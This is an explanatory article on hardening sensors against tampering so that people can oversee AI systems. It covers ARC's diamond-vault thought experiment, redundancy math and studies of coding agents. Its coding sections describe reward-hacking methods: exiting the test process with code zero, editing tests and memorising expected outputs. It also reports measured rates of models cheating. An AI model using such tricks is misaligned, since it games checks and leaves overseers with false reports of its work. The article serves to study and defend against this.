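# Hardening sensors against tampering as a way to oversee AI

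## What sensor tampering is and where the proposal comes from

Sensor hardening is a proposed safeguard for AI systems that people judge by measurements because they cannot watch or understand everything the systems do. A *sensor* is anything whose output people use to judge what an AI did, such as a camera, a log, a suite of software tests or an inspector's report. An AI that earns approval for good readings can get them by doing the *intended task*, which is whatever its overseers want done. It can also get them by *tampering*, which means interfering with the sensors, their inputs or their records so that the sensors report a good outcome that did not occur. *Hardening* means changing the sensors and what surrounds them to make tampering harder. The aim is to make tampering harder than the intended task, so that doing the task is the easiest way to get good readings.

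The proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on how to get AI systems to do what people intend. It grew out of a thought experiment about a diamond.

### The vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary building, the SmartVault, that holds a diamond and a great many sensors and actuators (moving parts that a computer can operate). The owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to combine the actuators to stop a sophisticated thief, so an AI operates them.

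This AI has two main parts. The *predictor* is a learned model that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries those actions out. The *planner* searches through many sequences for one whose forecast footage looks good. People decide what looks good by rating forecast footage, and another model learns to imitate their ratings so that the search can cover far more plans than anyone could review. Some plans are simple enough for a person to follow from start to finish, but for many others the raters can judge only the forecast footage.

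Tampering can score as well as protecting the diamond because plans are scored only on their forecast footage. The planner looks for the sequence of actions *a* that maximizes S(P(*o*, *a*)), where *o* is the footage so far, P(*o*, *a*) is the forecast footage and S is the score that footage receives. Suppose plan *g* keeps the thief out, while plan *t* lets him leave with the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. A good predictor forecasts the same footage for both, so P(*o*, *g*) = P(*o*, *t*), and the two scores are equal for any S. More careful raters do not help if the pictures are the same. A more accurate predictor does not help either, since it is already correct to forecast that the camera will show a diamond in both cases.

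Which kind of plan the vault carries out then depends on which the search finds more easily. Suppose, with invented numbers, that among a million candidate plans, ten protect the diamond, a thousand fool the camera, and all 1,010 get a perfect score. A planner that picks at random from those 1,010 will choose a fooling plan about 99 times in 100. This is why the proposal depends on how hard it is to find a plan that fools the camera compared with one that protects the diamond. Tampering can also happen without anyone wanting it, since the owner wanted a safe diamond and the planner only searches until it finds a high score.

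The same thing can happen without a separate planner. Neyman (2023), in *Heuristic Arguments*, a talk on ARC's research, describes an OpenAI experiment in which researchers tried to train a robot arm to grasp a yellow ball. The arm instead learned to position itself in front of the camera so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. Rewarding the arm for what looked good on camera was enough to produce this behavior, though the experiment was a toy one and the trick was easy to spot once someone looked.

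### From asking the predictor to telling mechanisms apart

Christiano and colleagues immediately considered the obvious remedy of adding many cameras that watch one another, so that an intruder would have trouble fooling all of them at once. They thought independent sensors were a sensible precaution but did not want to rely on them. A sophisticated enough AI might defeat any such array. If the array held, it would be because circumstances happened to be favorable, and ARC wanted a training method that works even in the worst case. They also disliked the idea of people installing ever more sensors to protect a diamond from their own security system.

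Their preferred approach was to use the predictor's internal state. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after a thief has covered the lens, its calculation must represent the covered lens somewhere. So one could train an extra output, which they call a reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. But people can supply correct answers only for episodes they understand. On those episodes, a reporter that translates the predictor's internal state into plain answers does exactly as well as one that predicts what a person would conclude from the footage, so the training data cannot distinguish them. Outside the training data the two differ, and the second kind of reporter answers that the diamond is safe whenever the footage would convince a human that it is.

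A year later the Alignment Research Center (ARC) was pursuing a different idea. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) describes treating the diamond's staying in the vault as the "normal" reason for it to appear on camera, then checking for each new plan whether the diamond appears for that reason or another. It is enough to detect that the picture has some other cause, without understanding how the tampering works. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* breaks the programme into three tasks: defining explanations with mathematical precision, finding explanations for a model's important behaviours, and checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour occurs because of a given explanation.

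That third task assumes that an efficient check exists. In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Alignment Research Center, December 2022), Paul Christiano considers the possibility that it does not. There he names hardening as a strategy and gives an argument for it, but as a fallback. He says the main hope is to find an efficient way of telling mechanisms apart, and he lists hardening first among the things one might still try if there is none.

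### A test that primes and 561 both pass

Christiano's best example of two mechanisms that are different but impossible to tell apart in practice comes from number theory. To check whether a whole number *n* is prime, the Fermat test raises a random smaller number *a* to the power *n*, divides the result by *n*, and passes *n* if the remainder is *a*. Every prime passes. Nearly all composite numbers fail, and a second choice of *a* catches most of the rest. But a few composites, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*.

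The smallest of them is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. If *p* is prime and does not divide *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 on division by *p*. Subtracting one from each factor of 561 gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So on division by any of the three factors that does not divide *a*, *a*⁵⁶⁰ leaves remainder 1 and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If a factor does divide *a*, both *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave remainder zero. Numbers that agree on division by 3, 11 and 17 also agree on division by 561, so 561 passes the test. It passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560, whereas a prime passes because it has no prime factor except itself.

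Random trials would almost never expose this. There are about 20 million Carmichael numbers below 10²¹, roughly one in 50 trillion, so a person who learned what "prime" means by watching numbers pass the test would have no reason to doubt it. But if a program searches for the smallest number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes the Fermat test for every *a*, it returns 561, because no prime above 3 is divisible by 3. This is an extreme case of Christiano's condition that selection goes wrong when the extra property requested is rare among primes and common among composites.

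In the vault example, passing the test corresponds to forecast footage that looks good, and being prime corresponds to a diamond that is safe. The Carmichael numbers correspond to plans that fool the camera, and the extra property corresponds to whatever makes a plan feasible for the planner to find and carry out. If predictors work like the Fermat test, a single calculation yields good footage both for plans that guard the diamond and for plans that fool the camera, and nothing inside it distinguishes the two. That would be worse than the situation ARC considered in 2021. In its earlier report, ARC assumed that the predictor contained the information and asked how to get it out, whereas here no efficient procedure could do so. A reporter could not learn to recognise tampering under those conditions, however well its training rewarded honest answers, and researchers who study the network's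 internal workings would face the same problem.

Such a predictor is sometimes merely ignorant, and then it needs more data, not a theory of safety. If a form of interference never appeared in the data and followed from nothing the predictor had learned, the predictor could not forecast its effects, and the planner would have no reason to choose it. The cases that matter are those where the predictor correctly forecasts good footage using the ordinary reasoning it learned in training. The planner can then competently select a plan that tampers with the sensors, even though no part of the system represents the plan as a deception. Christiano grants that one could decline to call this a failure of alignment, depending on what "knowledge" means, but he thinks the label matters little if the outcome is the same.

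Christiano concedes that the analogy has a weak point, since better tests exist. The Rabin–Miller test keeps halving the exponent and checks the remainder each time. For *n* = 561 and *a* = 2, the remainders of 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ are both 1, but that of 2¹⁴⁰ is 67. The square of 67 therefore leaves remainder 1, and if 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could have squares that do so. So this test can distinguish the two mechanisms, and Christiano admits he has no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms for which no efficient discriminator is known. He remains doubtful because mathematicians had the Fermat test for a long time and found the stronger ones only in the 1970s. Training might likewise find the weak test and miss the strong one. He put the chance that a precise version of "distinct mechanisms can always be distinguished" is true, and strong enough to rule out tampering, at perhaps 20 per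 cent. He offered this figure as a guess, but it explains why he wrote down alternatives to the solution he was hoping for.

Christiano lists two related approaches alongside hardening. In the first, the sensors need only be robust enough that nobody tampers with them by accident, and the overseers try to detect when the process that proposes actions is aiming to tamper. The second tries to show that an AI that really understands its surroundings cannot be in the position of the Fermat test, and then to check that the AI has this understanding. Only full hardening needs no insight into the AI's reasoning. Christiano found it more plausible than it sounds, because it is hard to imagine a human rebellion in the modern world succeeding without leaving a trace, but he worried that it depends on how predictors generalise and on a balance of power that favours the defenders.

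### An agent that passes its tests without fixing the program

Sensor tampering can be seen today in coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software on their own. Their sensors are also programs. A *verifier* is the program that checks an agent's work and assigns its score, usually by running a set of tests. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score without doing the intended task, and tampering is one form of it.

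Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a faulty function. The verifier starts a process that loads the function and compares its answers with the expected ones. Every process returns a number when it ends, and zero conventionally means that nothing went wrong. Instead of fixing the function, the agent adds a line at the top of its solution that immediately ends the process with the number zero. The verifier reads the zero and records a pass, although no comparison has run. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes this trick and another that makes every comparison succeed whatever the function returns. If training reinforces whatever scores well, it reinforces the early exit as readily as an honest repair, for the same reason that the planner could not prefer plan *g* to plan *t*.

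It can be hard to tell whether an agent passed its tests honestly. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) addresses this with self-contradictory test files, some of which expect two different outputs for the same input. No honest program can pass every test, so a full pass shows that the agent cheated. The experimenters told the agent not to touch the test file. The paper sorts 166 edits from 42 hacked runs using a list of possible mechanisms, which includes counters that change the function's answer from one call to the next, branches that recognise a test's input and return the expected output, and changes to the tests themselves. Of these three, only changing the tests is clearly tampering. With a counter or a memorised answer, the tests run as written and correctly report what the function returned, but they check too little. Locking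 the test file would stop an agent from rewriting the tests but would not prevent the other two mechanisms.

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) uses the term "evaluation-harness tampering" for the plainest kind of sensor tampering, in which an agent changes the testing software or its environment instead of fixing the program. It also lists cases where an agent looks up the published fix online. In those cases the program may well be correct, and the test result is misleading only about how the agent arrived at the fix.

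A verifier can also be a learned model, but then the worry about sophistication returns. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* considers training an AI against a model that estimates how likely each of the AI's outputs is to be catastrophic. It points out that an AI "smarter" than this detector could find ways to get a low estimate for a catastrophic output.

In Christiano's sketch of the hardening strategy, overseers deploy many redundant sensors, study and attack them to learn how they can fail, use AI systems to help build and understand them, and apply a very conservative standard whenever tampering might have produced the observations. They first have to decide what it means for tampering to be "harder than the task" for the particular job. They also have to protect the path each reading takes from the sensor to the record they will judge.

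## Setting the target: what "harder than the task" requires

Whether tampering is harder than the task depends on how the planner searches. In the vault example, the planner picked at random among plans with a perfect score, so the chance of tampering depended on how many of those plans involved it. The rarity of tampering plans gives much less protection against a planner that looks for the single best score.

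### Planners that keep whatever passes

Suppose a planner draws plans at random from some source, such as a language model, and keeps every plan that passes. Let *s* be the share of drawn plans that pass by doing the task, and *t* the share that pass by tampering. After *N* draws, the planner has kept about *sN* plans that do the task and *tN* that tamper, so tampering plans make up about *t*/(*s* + *t*) of those it keeps.

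The same sensors can be safe for an easy task and unsafe for a hard one. Suppose *t* is 1 in 100,000. On a task where *s* is 1 in 1,000, a million draws yield on average about 1,000 honest passes and 10 tampering ones, so tampering makes up about 1 per cent of passes. On a harder task where *s* is 1 in 10 million, a million draws yield the same 10 tampering passes but on average only 0.1 honest ones, so tampering makes up about 99 per cent.

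Rearranged, the formula gives a target for hardening. To keep the share of tampering below *r*, overseers need *t* to be below *rs*/(1 − *r*). For a 1 per cent share on the harder task, that is about 1 in a billion, so they would have to make successful tampering some 10,000 times rarer than it is. They could also limit the search to 10,000 draws, which would give the planner only about a 10 per cent chance of keeping any plan. But a plan it did keep would still be 99 per cent likely to be tampering.

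Measurements from mathematics and programming fit this pattern, though most of them concern wrong answers that pass a weak check, not tampering. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a manual check of solutions that reached the right final answer. Fewer than 5 per cent had faulty or incomplete reasoning at the easiest level, against 30 per cent at the hardest, although the rise was not steady in between. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) took programs that had passed a standard set of tests, written by models of different strengths, and ran them on a longer hidden set. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing programs that failed the hidden tests. Repeated sampling could not fix this, because it does not change the share of passes that are false.

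More attempts do change which tasks produce a pass. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the same ratio for AI training on mathematics problems and notes that extra attempts bring in problems the model can rarely solve, where a pass is more likely to be false. To test this, the experimenters replaced the correct answer with "0" in a fifth of the problems. The model found solutions matching the false answer in 4.3 per cent of cases with two attempts per problem, and in 28.1 per cent with 16. So a planner that keeps trying until every task has a pass will spend its extra attempts on the tasks where *s* is lowest.

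Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, come closer to testing the comparison, because they made the task harder while leaving the same kinds of shortcut available. They gave models three puzzle games, each with a hidden answer file and a bug in its code, and raised the difficulty over five levels, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. For most models and games, models used a shortcut in a larger share of runs as difficulty rose. Each model played only ten runs per level of each game, and reading an answer file is reward hacking but not tampering, but the trend is in the expected direction. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found less cheating on larger datasets. It suggests that more data makes the honest signal easier to find, and that agents take the shortcut more often when it is the easiest way to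 get a high score.

These agents could look around and change their approach, so *t*/(*s* + *t*) is only a rough model of them. The value of *t* also depends on who is attacking, not just on the sensors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) compared two language models of different sizes on mathematics problems, using 19 learned models to score their answers. Under 16 of the 19, the larger model's wrong answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the smaller model's. Resetting the threshold for each model removed the difference. A pass-or-fail test has no threshold to reset, so overseers have to estimate *t* again whenever a stronger model arrives. These results are consistent with those of Stroebl and colleagues, because a stronger model also gives fewer wrong answers, and its *s* can grow faster than its *t*. But on a task that remains out of reach, *s* stays near zero while *t* grows.

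### Planners that take the highest score

Suppose the planner ranks plans by their predicted chance of producing good readings and carries out the top one. A tampering plan with a predicted chance of 99 per cent then beats honest work at 95 per cent. The planner will tamper if its search finds even one such plan, however rare they are.

How likely that is depends on the size of the search. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) discusses best-of-*n* selection, which draws *n* candidates and returns the one with the highest score. Whether it finds a rare exploit depends on the exploit's initial probability and the number of draws. If each draw has probability *t* of being a tampering plan, the probability of drawing at least one is 1 − (1 − *t*)ⁿ. The table uses the sensors from above and the easy task, with *s* at 1 in 1,000 and *t* at 1 in 100,000, and assumes that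 any tampering plan outscores every honest one.

| Plans drawn | Chance of tampering if the planner picks at random among passing plans | Chance of tampering if the planner takes the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | over 99.9% |

So a task that was safe with random picking becomes unsafe with maximising once the number of draws approaches 1/*t*. A planner that builds plans step by step, using what it has learned about the sensors, may need far fewer draws.

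Strong optimisation can favour a hack even when its score advantage is tiny. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) works through an example with three possible outputs. Two are ordinary, with a 49 per cent chance each, and the third is a "hack" with a 2 per cent chance. The better ordinary output is acceptable 90 per cent of the time and scores 0.62, while the hack is acceptable only 40 per cent of the time and scores 0.64. Before any optimisation, average acceptability is about 74 per cent. As the pressure to raise the score increases without limit, all the probability moves to the hack because it scores 0.02 higher, and acceptability falls to 40 per cent.

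Many real procedures lie between random picking and maximising. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) analyse a version of best-of-*n* that can be adjusted from picking evenly among the candidates to always taking the one with the highest score. As the selection gets stricter, true quality often rises at first and then falls, and they call the turning point the "hacking threshold". Stopping there requires locating the threshold, and their method for doing so needs examples with both the score and the true quality. Overseers who rely on sensors usually lack the true quality.

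Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more cautious planner called a "quantilizer", which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). It ranks plans by score and picks at random from the top fraction *q*, so it can take any particular plan at most 1/*q* times as often as an unselective random draw would. If *q* is 1 in 100 and *t* is 1 in 100,000, it tampers successfully at most once in 1,000 choices. *when to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that no other rule with the same cap achieves a higher average score, whereas full optimisation has no such guarantee. But the cap also applies to honest plans, so on the harder task above, where *s* is 1 in 10 million, it would succeed honestly at most once in 100,000 choices. It is safer mainly because it rarely succeeds at tasks that need a strong search, which are the ones where people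 would most want a capable AI.

Against a maximising planner, hardening has to push the predicted score of every tampering plan the search can find below that of the best honest plan. Making tampering plans rare is not enough. In the example above, the score for tampering has to fall from 99 per cent to below 95. If the best honest plan for another task has only a 60 per cent chance, tampering has to score below 60. The overseers also need a margin, because predictions contain errors and a search over many plans favours those whose chances have been overestimated. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

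Cost, time and the risk of detection can provide some of that margin, but only if the planner's score includes them. Suppose a pass earns 100 points. The honest plan passes with 95 per cent probability and loses 5 points for the resources it uses, for an expected score of 90. Tampering passes with 99 per cent probability and loses 1 point, for an expected score of 98. If an inspection catches one tampering attempt in ten and each detection deducts 100 points, tampering's expected score drops to 88, below the honest plan's 90.

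If the planner ranks plans only by their final readings, however, a slow, expensive tampering plan can rank just as high as a quick, cheap one. Overseers can then discard any plan that exceeds a fixed budget or deadline, and making tampering slower or more expensive helps once it pushes tampering past those limits. An alarm included in the readings also helps if the predictor can forecast it, because a plan that would set it off gets a lower predicted score. An inspection that the predictor doesn't account for may catch tampering afterwards but can't make the planner avoid it.

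*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a more general reason to worry about maximising. It proves, in a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximising an imperfect stand-in for the true goal brings about catastrophe unless the stand-in carries an astronomical amount of information. It also proves that an imperfect stand-in can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This fits the table above, where the same sensors are adequate for a small search but useless for a large one.

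### Sensors that nobody corrupts by accident

In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano lists both full hardening and a weaker target, sensors that nobody can corrupt without "trying". He thinks sensors that withstand randomly generated actions are much easier to build than sensors that withstand a powerful AI.

Resisting tampering by random actions is a low bar, since no useful planner generates its actions randomly. A useful planner needs a *proposer*, a process that suggests coherent and competent actions, and competence raises both the chance of doing the task (*s*) and the chance of successful tampering (*t*). The hope is that overseers can harden the sensors enough to keep *t* low for any proposer that is competent but not aiming to tamper, so that only one specifically trying to tamper would succeed.

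Overseers must then recognise when the proposer is trying to tamper. To do this, they have to show that the proposer can distinguish deliberate tampering from actions meant to do the task, even if the predictor cannot. Christiano regards this as the main obstacle. If a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing tampering from doing the task, a proposer might be able to suggest successful plans without distinguishing them either.

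He does not think the one follows automatically from the other, though, and his evidence is that the prime-number example is hard to adapt. A known recipe for Carmichael numbers, the composites that pass the Fermat test, shows why. If 6*k* + 1, 12*k* + 1 and 18*k* + 1 are all prime, their product is a Carmichael number. With *k* = 1 this gives 7 × 13 × 19 = 1729. A procedure that uses this recipe computes the factors, so anyone who inspects it can tell that its output is not prime. A full counterexample would need a procedure that is good at producing Carmichael numbers but contains nothing that distinguishes them from primes. The lack of an obvious one is mildly encouraging, but it falls far short of proving that deliberate tampering always leaves a recognisable trace in the proposer.

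There is also an objection to the first step. However well people harden the sensors, a simple plan remains, which is to build an outside agent to tamper with them. Better sensors make that agent's job harder, but they do not make the plan itself more complicated. So a proposer has some minimum chance of hitting on it by accident, and hardening cannot push *t* below that minimum.

Christiano replies that the outside agent must itself act deliberately to tamper. If deliberate tampering is recognisable, an efficient procedure for detecting it still exists, but the evidence is now in the outside agent. He finds it plausible that the approach works with outside agents if and only if it works without them. He would therefore solve the simpler case first and handle delegation with separate tactics, such as closely supervising what the AI sets in motion.

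That seems a fair way to order the research, and it shows that the objection does not rule out the approach in principle. It is less reassuring in practice, because overseers who can inspect their own planner may be unable to inspect an agent it has built elsewhere. The objection also matters more for harder tasks. Suppose the minimum is 1 in a billion, an invented figure. If *s* is 1 in 10 million, tampering through outside agents makes up about 1 per cent of what a sampling planner keeps. If *s* is 1 in a trillion, it makes up 99.9 per cent. The minimum therefore limits how difficult a task overseers can safely hand over, even if they harden the sensors perfectly against everything else.

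### Ability and inclination

People who test sensors usually tell the attacker to cheat. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026), for instance, prompts the attacking AI to hack and lets it read the verifier's code. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts or tasks in which an attacker gets a passing score without doing the task. In these tests, it measures what the attacker can do with that help, not how often the same model would cheat if simply asked to do the work.

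Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents*, measured both. Under ordinary instructions, 17 models cheated in 30.5 per cent of attempts at open-ended research tasks and in 2.9 per cent of attempts at tasks that required one specific program. When the prompt permitted cheating, 74.6 per cent of attempts succeeded by cheating. Permission cannot account for the whole difference, because the experimenters used different tasks in that condition and set the pass marks above the best honest results they had found, so *s* was very low. They describe the permitted condition as a stress test and "not an estimate of deployment prevalence".

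For a sampling planner, the relevant *t* is the rate at which it tampers successfully in normal use, which an attack success rate will often overestimate. The ability to tamper is a much better guide to the risk from a maximising planner, because its search will tend to use any tampering plan that it can find and that scores highly. An attack test can still underestimate the danger if its attacker is weaker than the planner or makes fewer attempts.

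A low inclination to tamper is also a poor safeguard. Roth and colleagues found that explicitly forbidding hacking reduced it in every model they tested but did not eliminate it. Inclination can also change with training. Wahi notes that behaviour that is rare in the original model may become common once a process repeatedly selects for high scores.

### What to write down first

Before choosing any sensors, an overseer should write down the task, what counts as honest success, and how often the AI is likely to achieve it. For a coding agent, the task might be "repair the reported fault without breaking anything else", and the overseer could estimate the success rate *s* from faults whose correct repair people already know. If the AI almost never succeeds on those, the overseer should expect most passes on harder faults to be false, and should perhaps not give the AI the harder faults at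 all.

The next thing to record is the attacker's capabilities and access, including which model it is, how many attempts it gets, whether it keeps the first pass or the best score, and whether it can read the verifier's code, change files, use the internet or start other agents. A test that gives the attacker less access can miss a great deal. For example, *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) reports one set of attacks by models that could not see the verifier's code. Resistance to those attacks would be weak evidence of resistance to a model that could see it.

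The last thing to set is the tolerated rate of tampering, which depends on the harm it would do. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and each false pass a penalty of up to 8. Even with free computing, the best number of attempts was often five or fewer, and for weak models it could be zero. In general, if one successful act of tampering does *c* times as much harm as an honest success does good, accepting passes is worthwhile only while tampering makes up less than 1/(1 + *c*) of them. If *c* is 99, the limit is 1 per cent.

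Even a 1 per cent rate of tampering among accepted plans is high if a single case would be a disaster. Among 100 accepted plans, the chance of at least one case would be 63 per cent, assuming the cases are independent. A stricter limit is also hard to confirm. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, people would have to audit about 3,000 accepted plans using a method the AI could not have corrupted, and find no tampering.

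## Choosing redundant sensors: how many, how different, and which to hold out

Christiano wanted many sensors because he thought a human rebellion today could hardly succeed without leaving a trace. The rebels would need a cover story that fit phone records, bank transfers, satellite pictures and thousands of witnesses, and these sources capture such different things that few single acts could falsify them all. *Redundancy* applies the same idea to an AI's work. Overseers measure one outcome in several ways, so that the AI would have to corrupt every measurement consistently to fake that outcome.

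### How many corrupt sensors an overseer can tolerate

If a tank has five thermometers, each perfectly accurate unless someone has corrupted it, then any disagreement between two of them means at least one reading is false. An attacker who corrupts four can make those four agree, but the fifth will still show the true temperature. To report a false temperature without any disagreement, the attacker has to corrupt all five.

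Working out the true temperature takes more uncorrupted thermometers than detecting tampering does. If two of five thermometers are corrupt, the other three agree and a majority vote gives the right answer. If three are corrupt, the attacker can make them agree on a false temperature, and the vote gives that instead. So with five sensors of one quantity, an overseer can detect up to four corrupt ones but correct for only two. With *p* such sensors, the overseer can detect up to *p* − 1 corrupt ones and correct for any number below *p*/2.

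*On Redundant Observability* (Lee, Shim and Eun, 2018) proves that, in general, an overseer can detect twice as many corrupt sensors as he can correct. Suppose two different temperatures could each produce the same five readings when *q* sensors are corrupt. The overseer could not tell which temperature was real. The honest readings for those two temperatures would differ at no more than 2*q* sensors, so an attacker who corrupted those sensors could turn one set of honest readings into the other without being detected. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (Mishra, Shoukry and colleagues, 2015) points out that the same relation holds for the codes that let a receiver detect or correct errors in a message.

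Detection is often enough for oversight, because an overseer who can reject an outcome does not need to know what really happened. But it lets a single faulty sensor block honest work.

Real sensors also have random errors, which make disagreement harder to interpret. Mishra and colleagues consider three sensors that measure the same quantity, one of which an adversary controls. If the sensors were exact, the two untampered ones would match and the third would stand out. With noise, all three usually differ, so a difference no longer indicates an attack. They therefore search for a pair of sensors whose readings, over a long enough period, are consistent with an estimate computed from that pair alone.

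Lee and colleagues assume instead that the noise has a known limit. If each honest thermometer is off by at most 1 degree, their rule for five thermometers raises an alarm when any reading differs from the average by more than √5, or about 2.2 degrees. Noise alone never sets off this alarm. If there is no alarm, the average is within about 3.2 degrees of the truth even if four thermometers are corrupt, because the one honest thermometer is within 2.2 degrees of the average and 1 degree of the truth. An attacker can therefore still shift the average a little without setting off the alarm, which matters a great deal if the tank must stay below 80 degrees and the average is 79, but hardly matters if the average is 60.

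### When the sensors measure different things

In most sets of sensors, different sensors measure different quantities. Control engineers call a system *observable* if they can work out its full state from its sensor readings over time, and *q-sparse observable* if it remains observable after they remove any *q* sensors. Overseers need *q*-sparse observability to detect *q* corrupt sensors, and 2*q*-sparse observability to correct for them.

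By this standard, a count of sensors can be misleading. Suppose ten cameras watch the vault's doors and one scale sits under the diamond. If a thief can tunnel in through the floor, only the scale would register the loss. The vault has 11 sensors but is not even 1-sparse observable, and if the thief corrupts the scale, none of the cameras will show that anything is wrong. Checking the condition for a large set of sensors is also slow, because engineers may have to test every combination, and there are about 850 million ways to remove 10 sensors from 40.

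An example in Liu's (2025) *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* shows why *q*-sparse observability is not enough to correct coordinated false readings. Liu claims that it is enough for correction, even when more than half the sensors are corrupt. If that were right, overseers could manage with far fewer sensors.

The example can be read as an object moving along a line at constant speed. Three sensors measure different combinations of its position *x* and speed *v*: *x* + 2*v*, *x*, and *x* + *v*. Two successive readings from any sensor that hasn't been tampered with are enough to work out both numbers. The object starts at position 1 with speed 2, and an attacker adds 2 to the first sensor's readings and 3 to the second's. The three sensors first read 7, 4 and 3, and then 9, 6 and 5. Used alone, the first sensor gives a starting position of 3, the second gives 4, and the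 third gives the correct value of 1.

Liu proves that the truth is always on such a list of candidates, and concludes that the overseer can correct the readings. But the same six readings would appear if the object had started at 4 and the attacker had subtracted 1 from the first sensor and 3 from the third. No procedure that uses only the readings can answer 1 in one case and 4 in the other. Liu concedes in a later remark that nobody can pick out the truth if it appears on the list only once.

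The weaker condition depends on the assumption that any two attacks being compared involve the same *q* sensors. Liu justifies this on the grounds that the set of corrupt sensors stays fixed over time. But an overseer who doesn't know which sensors are corrupt has to compare explanations in which different sensors are corrupt, and two such explanations can involve 2*q* sensors in total.

Liu's methods work when the false readings disagree with one another. In a test with six sensors, four of them corrupt, the two uncorrupted sensors indicated the same state and the other four each indicated a different one, so the matching pair gave the right answer. An attacker who made two false sensors agree would have produced a second matching pair. Liu considers this very hard because the attacker would have to know the system's equations and solve them. A planner that can predict the readings well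 may find it much easier, and placing a picture in front of several cameras makes them agree without any calculation. *Sparsity in control problems* (Ballotta, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) still gives 2*q*-sparse observability as the necessary and sufficient condition for a unique answer, and overseers of a capable AI should meet that condition.

Ballotta and colleagues also explain that adding sensors does not solve the problem by itself, because each new sensor may give a false reading too. The problem can be solved only if we assume that the attacker can reach just a few sensors. Control engineers usually justify this assumption on the grounds that the sensors are spread over a wide area and the attacker has limited resources. Neither reason helps much if one action can corrupt many sensors.

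### Shared causes and false alarms

Suppose three sensors each fail 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. Now suppose 5 per cent of failures have a *common cause*, a single fault that defeats all three sensors, such as a bug in the software they share. The probability that all three fail together is then about 0.05 × 0.01, or 5 in 10,000, about 500 times higher than if their failures were independent.

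Adding more copies of the same sensor hardly reduces the chance that they all fail together. With ten sensors that share the fault, the chance that all ten fail independently is negligible, but the shared fault still makes them fail together 5 times in 10,000. Cutting the shared fault's portion of failures from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would lower that rate to 1 in 10,000.

Extra sensors also produce extra false alarms. If each of 20 sensors independently raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of honest plans, 18 per cent of those plans will set off at least one alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰). If one plan in 1,000 involves tampering, and tampering always sets off an alarm, overseers would have to investigate about 183 of every 1,000 plans, and only one of those would involve tampering.

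Responding only when at least two sensors raise an alarm would cut false alarms to 1.7 per cent of honest plans. But if the set consists of 19 cameras and one scale, a replica of the diamond might fool every camera and set off only the scale, and the new rule would ignore that single alarm.

These failure rates describe accidents. An attacker who finds a common cause can use it every time, even though it accounts for only 5 per cent of ordinary failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that faking one camera's feed takes 10 hours of work and making a convincing replica of the diamond takes 50. The attacker will fake the feeds if there are two cameras, but will make the replica if there are 20, because faking 20 feeds would take 200 hours. Adding cameras beyond the fifth does not make the easiest attack any harder. Adding a scale might, because the replica must then have the right weight.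 A probe that measures how well the stone conducts heat would help more, because diamond conducts heat far better than glass.

Software tests can share a weakness in the same way. A coding agent that ends the testing process early with the exit code for success can defeat a thousand tests as easily as ten if they all run in that process. Running the program separately and comparing its output from outside is a different kind of check, and so is having a person read the changes. A recorder that stores every sensor's readings can also be a shared weakness. Before adding a sensor, overseers should therefore look for the easiest single action that would fool both it and the existing ones. If that action is easy, the new sensor mainly protects against accidents.

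### Learning from rewards that may be false

Similar thresholds apply when an AI has to use possibly corrupt readings to learn what people want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves among a finite number of situations, or *states*. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, which measures what the designers want, and an observed reward, which is the only one the agent receives. A state is corrupt if the two differ.

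"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" describes a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. It also describes an agent in a boat-racing game that learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets for a high score while losing every race. The paper evaluates agents by *regret*, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew its environment fully from the start.

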